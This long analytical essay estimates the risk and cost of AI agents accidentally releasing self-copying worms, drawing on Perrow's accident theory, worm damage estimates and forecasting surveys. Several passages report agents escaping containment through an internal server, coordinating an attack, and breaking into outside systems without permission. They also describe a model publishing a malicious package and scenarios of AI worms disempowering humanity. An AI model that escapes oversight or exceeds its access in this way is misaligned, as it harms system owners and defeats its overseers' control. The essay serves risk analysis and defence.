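Perrow argued that a system is prone to these accidents if it is complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, so small faults can combine into a failure that the operators don't understand. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mix-up in one department rarely disrupts the others. Perrow rated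 nuclear power plants high on both complexity and coupling.

He also warned that safety devices add complexity. In 1966 part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a piece of metal that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

OpenAI's software server failed in a similar way. It was meant partly to keep agents off the public internet, but the agents used it to communicate with each other and then to get out. Silicon Prairies applies Perrow's phrase to the attack in the title of its article. Computer networks also fit the theory well, because they contain a vast number of programs from different makers and a worm can cross them in minutes.

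Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, questioned how far Perrow's pessimism was justified. They studied organisations that did dangerous, complicated work with very few serious accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These "high-reliability organisations" treated small errors as signs of larger problems, trained constantly, and had people check one another's work. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop aircraft from landing if he saw something wrong on the flight deck.

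Perrow's supporters reply that these organisations had unusual advantages: money, leaders who put safety first, and long experience with equipment that changed slowly. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the good safety record suggested, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

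The July attack was avoidable, which supports the Berkeley researchers in one respect. Staff had noticed agents using the server in unexpected ways, and an organisation that took small errors as seriously as an aircraft carrier's crew does would probably have stopped the tests in June. OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause work unless they can rule out a problem resembles the carrier's rule about landings.

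But an AI company can't easily operate like an aircraft carrier. A carrier's crew can practise with the same aircraft for years, whereas AI developers release new models every few months, and each may be able to do something the last one couldn't. The later discoveries at OpenAI also fit Perrow's theory, because agents and outside reviewers kept finding new ways through even after a major security effort.

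Perrow advised making dangerous systems simpler or loosening the connections between their parts, and abandoning the worst ones. Simplifying the internet isn't realistic, but people can loosen the connections within it by separating networks, limiting how many computers an agent may change in an hour, and installing updates on a few machines first. If the office agent's program had been limited to changing ten machines a day, somebody might well have noticed it at the supplier before it reached many others.

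Davis recommended abandoning one technology, self-replicating robots. He told AI Impacts that researchers shouldn't build them at all, though many in AI safety assumed they would have to find a way to build them safely. A company could apply the same rule to software by forbidding its agents to write programs that copy themselves. The company would lose little, since a central server can do most of the useful work, but the rule would be hard to enforce when an agent writes more code than anyone reads.

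### Learning from small failures

Many security experts would say that nobody expects to prevent every failure, and that security improves because people learn from failures. The Morris worm led to the creation of CERT. Silicon Prairies argues that we should expect and even welcome incidents like the Hugging Face attack because they prepare institutions for worse ones. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, expects AI models to behave more and more like computer viruses, with "a really bumpy road" in the near term. He thinks things could improve in the long term if the industry acts now, according to NYU's *AI Models Are Behaving Unexpectedly*.

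The response to the Morris worm shows how slow this learning can be. CERT's founders announced the team within weeks, but building a wider network of response teams took about 15 years, mainly because people had to learn to trust one another. When the Melissa worm spread in 1999, large parts of the world still had no response team.

To learn, people also have to find out what went wrong. Companies decide for themselves which incidents to disclose, so Papernot wants governments to make reporting compulsory. Mickens points out that the public can't tell whether escapes like those in July had already happened many times. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests the early disclosures covered only a small part of it.

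In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a full investigation should examine whether the developer's planned fixes address the underlying causes, and could take weeks or months. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. That may have been long enough to repair the configuration error and many other flaws, but it was probably too short to find out why the company's models keep looking for ways out.

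Even good investigators need small failures to learn from before a large one happens. If one accident in 100 were catastrophic, the chance that the first 20 were all small would be 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, so people would probably have plenty of opportunity to learn. If one in ten were catastrophic, the chance would fall to 12 per cent. These proportions are invented, but the real one could rise as agents become more capable and people give them access to more machines. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on Planned Obsolescence that this major warning "might be the last one we get".

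Learning from mistakes works badly if people can't undo the first large one. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update, and PyPI could remove Claude's malicious package, but AFP notes that an AI worm on household devices would have no central off switch. Davis's assurance that people can switch a machine off applies to the agent that wrote the worm, but not to the worm's copies on millions of other people's computers. His exception for shutdowns with serious consequences would also apply to many of those computers. A hospital, for example, can stop a worm by turning off its machines, but it needs them to treat patients.

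Experts can reduce this danger by building an off switch into any program that copies itself. The Xerox researchers could stop their worm with a single network message, and Guan and colleagues made sure theirs wouldn't run by accident outside the laboratory. Both teams knew they were making a worm, but if an agent writes one as a quick way to install an update, people may not think to ask for an off switch.

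## How likely is such an accident, and how much damage could it do?

A self-spreading program that got out of control could plausibly do tens of billions of dollars of damage, and in an extreme case perhaps $100 billion or more. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how likely an AI system is to start such an outbreak by accident. The published probabilities are for deliberate attacks or for much broader AI disasters.

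### Worst-case worms

Most estimates of the damage from a future worm multiply the number of machines it would reach by a cost per machine. Both numbers are very uncertain, and the published estimates all assume a deliberate attack.

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had helped to model Code Red, estimated the worst damage that a well-funded attacker could do with a computer worm. Their hypothetical worm would attack widely used parts of Windows, corrupt files, wipe disks and overwrite the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer. They put the direct damage at $50 billion or more. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2004) reports that this figure came from the lower values of their inputs. *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004) gives their full range as $52 billion to $103 billion.

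Bradner (2004) adds that such an attack could infect up to 50 million computers, and that Weaver and Paxson counted the damage to home computers as zero. Their former co-author Staniford thought the true figure could be "substantially larger".

Donelan made the opposite objection, perhaps not entirely seriously, that a worm might not add much to companies' costs, since some people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year and companies had presumably budgeted for it. This makes sense if computers need rebuilding one at a time. But a company that can rebuild five computers a week can't suddenly rebuild 5,000, and its staff can't borrow a colleague's machine if the worm has wiped that one too.

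Halstead and Righetti estimated in several ways what worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya would have cost in 2017. In the simplest, WannaCry has no off switch, nobody has a patch, and the number of infected machines doubles every 1.2 hours. After eight more hours, the worm has reached 24 million machines and done $210 billion in damage. After a total of 13 more hours, it has reached 444 million, more than the 400 million that were vulnerable, and the damage is $3.9 trillion.

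They don't believe the larger figures, partly because a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines. The equation that fitted Code Red gives about 205 million infected machines after those 13 hours, instead of 444 million. At the same cost per machine, that would still come to $1.8 trillion, so their other objections matter more. Defenders would have begun taking computers offline. The cost per machine would also have fallen, because a company with a tenth of its computers infected may already have to shut down, so infecting the rest adds less. Technicians who have learned to clean the first million computers can also use the same method on the next million.

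Halstead and Righetti also calculated that NotPetya would have cost $408 billion if the whole world had lost the same share of GDP as Ukraine, 0.5 per cent. But that percentage comes from Ukraine's finance minister, and they can't verify it. In the news article that reported it, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

Another estimate by Halstead and Righetti covers the cost of replacing computers but not the lost work. An official said that NotPetya had destroyed 5 per cent of Ukraine's computers. The same share of the world's 2 billion computers is 100 million, and they assume that each would cost $500 to replace. They give the total as $25 billion, but 100 million times $500 is $50 billion.

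Finally, they looked at three scenarios that the insurer Lloyd's published in 2019 and described as unlikely but plausible. In each one, malicious software arrives by email, spreads through companies' networks and encrypts their files. The damage ranges from $85 billion to $193 billion.

| Outbreak | Machines | Damage | Damage per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, as it happened | 670,000 | $10 billion | $15,000 |
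| Weaver and Paxson's worst case | Up to 50 million | $50 billion | $1,000 |
| Lloyd's mildest scenario | 30 million | $85 billion | $2,800 |
| Lloyd's harshest scenario | About 73 million | $193 billion | $2,600 |
| WannaCry with eight more hours | 24 million | $210 billion | $8,800 |

The worst-case totals in the last two rows are similar, at about $200 billion, but they rest on very different assumptions. Lloyd's assumes three times as many machines as the other estimate, at less than a third of the cost per machine.

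After weighing all of these, Halstead and Righetti settled on their figure of around $100 billion for 2017. For a worm today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. They think security has improved enough since 2017 that the worst outcomes are barely feasible.

Amodei puts the damage from his hypothetical internet-wide botnet higher, at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He doesn't appear to have explained how he arrived at that figure. At Lloyd's cost of about $2,600 per machine, $200 billion of damage would require about 77 million machines, which isn't an absurd number for a botnet that had taken over the internet.

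But a botnet doesn't necessarily harm the machines it controls. Halstead and Righetti think the damage from a botnet depends heavily on whom it attacks, and that a worm can do more harm by destroying data on a great many machines. A swarm that had taken the machines for their computing power would have a reason to keep them working. To reach Amodei's figure, it would probably have to wipe them anyway or knock out a few services that banks, airlines and many other companies depend on.

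### Would an accident do less damage than an attack?

An accident would probably do less damage than an attack that reached the same number of machines, because nobody would have designed the code to be destructive. For example, Weaver and Paxson's worm could detect that it was on a laptop and wait to destroy the machine until someone reconnected it to a network, the kind of feature that accidental code would have only by chance.

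Most of the cost of an outbreak comes from lost business rather than computer repairs. In Lloyd's mildest scenario, lost productivity and consumption account for $50 billion of the $85 billion total, and knock-on losses at other companies account for another $26 billion. Cleaning up costs $8 billion, and ransoms cost about $1 billion. An update that stops computers from starting would interrupt business too, although technicians could probably fix it faster than they could recover encrypted files.

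The CrowdStrike failure gives a rough idea of what such an accident might cost. The estimated cost of $5.4 billion, divided among 8.5 million machines, comes to about $640 each. The true cost was higher, because the estimate covers only the largest US companies but the machines were all over the world.

Suppose the office agent's update program starts on the company's four hundred computers and the number of machines it has reached doubles every day. The table shows how long it would take to do $10 billion in damage if every machine it reached eventually failed.

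| Cost per machine | Machines needed for $10 billion | Time to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| $640, as with CrowdStrike | 16 million | 15 days |
| $2,600, as in Lloyd's harshest scenario | 3.8 million | 13 days |
| $15,000, as with NotPetya | 670,000 | 11 days |

The highest cost per machine is 23 times the lowest, but that changes the timing by less than five days. It matters more whether anyone can stop the program within about two weeks. People would certainly know that something was wrong. If one in six of the affected computers had failed by day 11, as in the earlier example with weekly restarts, that would be more than 100,000 computers. But people would still have to find the cause and get thousands of companies to remove the program.

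In some ways an accident could be worse than an attack, because attackers often hold back. Russia tried to confine NotPetya to Ukraine, and Halstead and Righetti think a simple change would have let it spread worldwide. Criminals avoid attracting too much police attention. The office program has no such limits, since its author never imagined it leaving the company.

An accidental worm may also have nobody controlling it. A criminal can shut down their own botnet, but the office agent finished its job on Sunday and no person knows how the program works. But once the company discovers the worm, it has good reason to help. It can give defenders a copy of the program and the agent's records, both of which an attacker would hide. Fear of lawsuits might make the company slower to disclose the worm.

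The lack of a destructive purpose seems more important than the lack of limits. A program that does nothing harmful on other people's machines can spread widely without costing $10 billion, as long as its traffic doesn't overwhelm their networks. Most accidental worms would probably be like that, but a few with a harmful side effect might do as much damage as a deliberate attack.

### What would it take to kill people?

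To cause mass death, a worm would have to either deprive many people of something they need to survive, such as power, clean water or hospital treatment, for longer than the backups last, or take control of dangerous machinery, which is much harder. Halstead and Righetti think it is very hard to cause physical damage through a cyberattack. They cite the head of the CIA at the time of Stuxnet, who estimated that the whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including spying and tests on mock centrifuges. The malicious software itself cost only millions or tens of millions.

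An accidental worm could stop the computers at a power company without any information about its turbines. Making the turbines dangerous would normally take spying and rehearsal, which no one would have done for an accident. Deaths from an accident would therefore be more likely to result from long outages than from machinery that the worm had made dangerous.

Engineers normally end an outage by repairing or replacing the computers. In Steinhardt's story about a government's cyberattack, this fails because the worm contains an AI model that keeps finding new ways to break in. The worm takes over replacement devices as fast as people install them, even if every earlier flaw has been fixed, and humanity permanently loses the use of its computers. A security researcher whom Steinhardt consulted was very unsure how far such a worm could spread. Security has improved since the Slammer worm, which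 might make it impossible to infect a large share of the world's computers, but a strong enough attack might overcome those improvements.

Extinction would require a way to kill people everywhere, including those who don't depend on computers. In Steinhardt's story about the physics facts, the model might eventually get hold of drones and missiles. Even then, he thought humanity wouldn't obviously lose, because he considered it "pretty resilient". The office program would never resist anyone, because it has no goals to protect.

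### What GovAI's forecasters expected

The most detailed forecasts come from a survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey was about misuse and didn't ask about AI accidents. They invited 33 people, some of them experts on cybersecurity and AI and the rest "superforecasters", who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments.

| | July–August 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
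|---|---|---|
| Experts who replied | 8 | 4 |
| Superforecasters who replied | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 21 | 17 |
| Questions about attackers' ability and willingness | Yes, over three months | Yes, over 12 months |
| Questions about a $10 billion attack and total damage | Yes | No |

The survey compared a world without further AI progress to one in which anyone can download an AI model that has no safeguards and makes elite exploits much easier to develop. In the second world, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the model enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled lone hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain this ability, though most of them presumably wouldn't want to release a worm.

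| Median forecast for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI makes elite exploits easier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a data-damaging worm attack costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such attacks, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion attack roughly tripled, and Halstead and Righetti summarise the rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold. The experts and the superforecasters agreed fairly well about how much AI would increase the risk of such an attack, but the experts' starting estimate of that risk was more than twice the superforecasters'.

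Halstead and Righetti think the respondents' damage estimates for a world without further AI progress are implausible. Between 2009 and 2025, only two data-damaging worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did at least $1 billion in damage. Together they cost an average of roughly $1 billion a year over that period, while the respondents expected at least ten times that.

Very unlikely disasters may explain part of the difference, because expected damage is an average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. The median expert gave a 0.095 per cent chance of total damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If damage in that range averaged $3 trillion, this would add nearly $3 billion to the expected damage. The median expert also gave a 20 per cent chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which would add at most $200 million. The total therefore depends far more on the first probability,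 which nobody can check, than on the second, which is based on experience.

Halstead and Righetti put more weight on a model that builds up the risk from its parts. It divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, they multiply the chance that it is able to launch a destructive worm in a given year by the chance that one of its members is willing to, which gives *p*ᵢ. The chance of at least one attack is then

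1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅).

For example, if only two classes posed a threat, with chances of 10 and 20 per cent, the total chance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent. If an attack did $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $2.8 billion a year. The model's results, based on the survey's answers and Halstead and Righetti's own, suggest that easier elite exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The uncertainty in each group's estimates spans a factor of 10 to 100.

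This model doesn't work for accidents because it depends on someone being willing to launch an attack. To cover accidents, it would have to replace willingness with how often an AI agent writes and releases self-copying code while doing something else. The closest the respondents came to this was a comment that less skilled attackers are more likely to cause massive damage by accident because they aim badly, but that describes a person misjudging a weapon, as happened with NotPetya.

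The survey is still relevant to one step of an accident, because an agent trying to get past a locked computer is more likely to find an elite exploit if AI makes them common. Most respondents thought it would help to keep the model private and train it to refuse dangerous requests, though mainly against less skilled attackers. Giving defenders the model early would help against accidents as well as attacks. Most respondents saw some benefit in four months of early access, but several doubted that this was long enough.

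The results are fragile, partly because Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. All the experts read a 16-page version of the study before answering. This version left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities, but it could still have persuaded the experts that elite exploits are the main bottleneck, so their agreement on this is weak evidence. Nobody can check the accuracy of most of the forecasts either, because they depend on a study that didn't take place.

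Halstead and Righetti also asked when AI would reach the level in their scenario. Their summary gives median forecasts of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, while a later section gives 2032 and 2030. They now call these forecasts conservative, meaning that AI will probably get there sooner. The respondents answered before Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos. In Anthropic's tests on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

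Halstead and Righetti still didn't think AI had reached the level in their scenario when they wrote, because Anthropic hadn't released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. None of the exploits Anthropic had described met all four parts of their definition of an elite exploit. One met every part except reach, because it worked on FreeBSD, an operating system that few servers use. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would be enough.

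### What other probabilities measure

Two other people have given probabilities that might seem to apply to an AI accident, but both were estimating something else.

| Who | Probability | Of what | On what assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 3–20% for each of four scenarios | That something like the scenario is possible | That AI is about as capable as he expected by 2030, with human-level planning |
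| Davis, 2019 | Under 1% | That autonomous AI will be one of our major problems within 200 years | None stated |

Steinhardt's scenarios are far worse than a $10 billion outbreak because they end in extinction, permanent human disempowerment or the permanent loss of essential infrastructure. He estimated the chance that such a scenario could happen, which is higher than the chance that it will. Only the scenario about the physics facts begins with a harmless request, and he found it less plausible than the one about the government's cyberattack, which begins with misuse.

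One reader of the physics story pointed out that if a single user could set off such a disaster, thousands of versions of it would be going on at once with a model that has a hundred million users. That would make a disaster more likely, but people would also probably see many failed or minor versions first and have a chance to respond.

In the interview with AI Impacts where he gave his figure, Davis distinguished AI becoming a major threat by itself from people using AI destructively, which he thought was fairly likely to cause serious harm. He also said he would be surprised if AI matched human abilities across the board within 50 years, and this influenced his view of the risk. The chance of an accidental worm could be higher than his estimate, because an outbreak could cost $10 billion and end within a month without making autonomous AI one of the world's major problems.

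### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to estimate how many such accidents to expect each year is to take the number of times a year that an AI agent gets into outside systems without permission, then multiply it by the share of those incidents that involve self-copying code, the share of those programs that spread widely, and the share of the widespread ones that do at least $10 billion in damage. All the inputs in this table are invented.

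| Input | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Share with self-copying code | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Share of those that spread widely | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Share of those that do $10 billion in damage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Catastrophes a year | 0.002 | 0.4 | 200 |

The low case gives an average of one catastrophe every 500 years, and the high case gives one every two and a half years. The chance of at least one in a given year is 0.2 per cent in the low case and 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33 per cent, in the high case. None of the four inputs looks extreme, yet the two rates differ by a factor of 200. Together, the number of incidents and the share that spread widely account for a factor of 50.

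The number of incidents depends on what we count. Only a handful of serious break-ins from 2026 are public, but OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If we include every case of an agent probing a stranger's website, the number is much higher, but the share of incidents that involve self-copying code must be much lower. Taking the number from a broad definition of an incident and the share from a narrow one would make the risk look much bigger than it is.

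The share of accidental viruses that spread widely depends mainly on whether agents have powerful exploits and how quickly people fix the flaws those exploits use. Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to increase the risk from worms for two weeks to three months after its release, because AI can help write patches but people still take time to install them. After that, the model could either raise or lower the risk. The share could therefore jump with each new model and then fall.

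The high case of 0.4 disasters a year is hard to believe of today's agents, based on a rough comparison with past worms. NotPetya was the only worm to do about $10 billion in damage from 2009 to 2025, a rate of one in 17 years, or about 0.06 a year. In the high case, AI agents would cause such disasters by accident about seven times as often as all the world's hackers and governments did on purpose. Attackers in those years were short of elite exploits, so the high case would be easier to believe if agents became much better at hacking and companies ran many more of them.

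### Why the steps can't be estimated separately

As with the five links in the chain, estimating these steps separately can give too low a figure, in this case because what makes a program spread may also make it destructive.

Suppose that nine in ten accidental self-copying programs rely on local passwords. One in 100 of these spreads widely, and one in 20 of those that do spread causes $10 billion in damage. The remaining tenth have an elite exploit, which gives them administrator rights on a great many machines. Half of these spread widely, and half of those that spread do $10 billion in damage. The true share of all programs that end in catastrophe is

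0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 per cent.

Estimating the two steps separately gives an average of 5.9 per cent for spreading and 9.5 per cent for doing great damage. Multiplying these gives 0.6 per cent, less than a quarter of the true share. This is too low because nearly all of the catastrophes come from the few programs with an elite exploit, and averaging obscures their effect.

Incidents aren't independent. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack because they had similar training and could exchange messages. A harmful tendency in one widely used model could cause dozens of incidents in a month, and retraining the model could end them all. A large outbreak would also affect the likelihood of another. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage from only the first major attack because that attack might prompt better security or inspire copycats. An accident would be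 less likely than an attack to inspire copycats, so incidents would probably become less frequent afterwards.

### What no cases in ten can tell us

None of the known incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems involved self-copying code. This is reassuring, but there have been too few incidents to show that the true share is small. Suppose there have been ten, which is about right under a fairly narrow definition. If a share *s* of all such incidents involve self-copying code, the chance of seeing none in ten is

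(1 − *s*)¹⁰.

This falls to 5 per cent when *s* is about 26 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true share could be as high as about one in four. Both of the invented shares in the table are compatible with the record. The chance of seeing no cases in ten would be 35 per cent if the share were 10 per cent, and 11 per cent if it were 20 per cent.

| Incidents without self-copying code | Highest share consistent with this (95% confidence) |
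|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The incidents aren't independent draws from the same group, although the formula treats them as if they were. Most came from a few models at two companies, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated incidents would. They also came mainly from hacking tests, and the share might be higher in ordinary jobs that involve thousands of machines.

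The share of incidents that involve self-copying code might also be far lower. If it were one in 10,000, a sample of ten incidents would almost certainly include none. Combined with the low case's other assumptions, that share would give one catastrophe every 500,000 years, so the true rate could be below the low case.

This is one of the easier uncertainties to reduce. Researchers could give agents ordinary maintenance jobs on large simulated networks, lock some of the machines, and count how often an agent writes a program that copies itself. If no agent did so in 300 independent trials, the true rate for similar jobs would probably be below 1 per cent.
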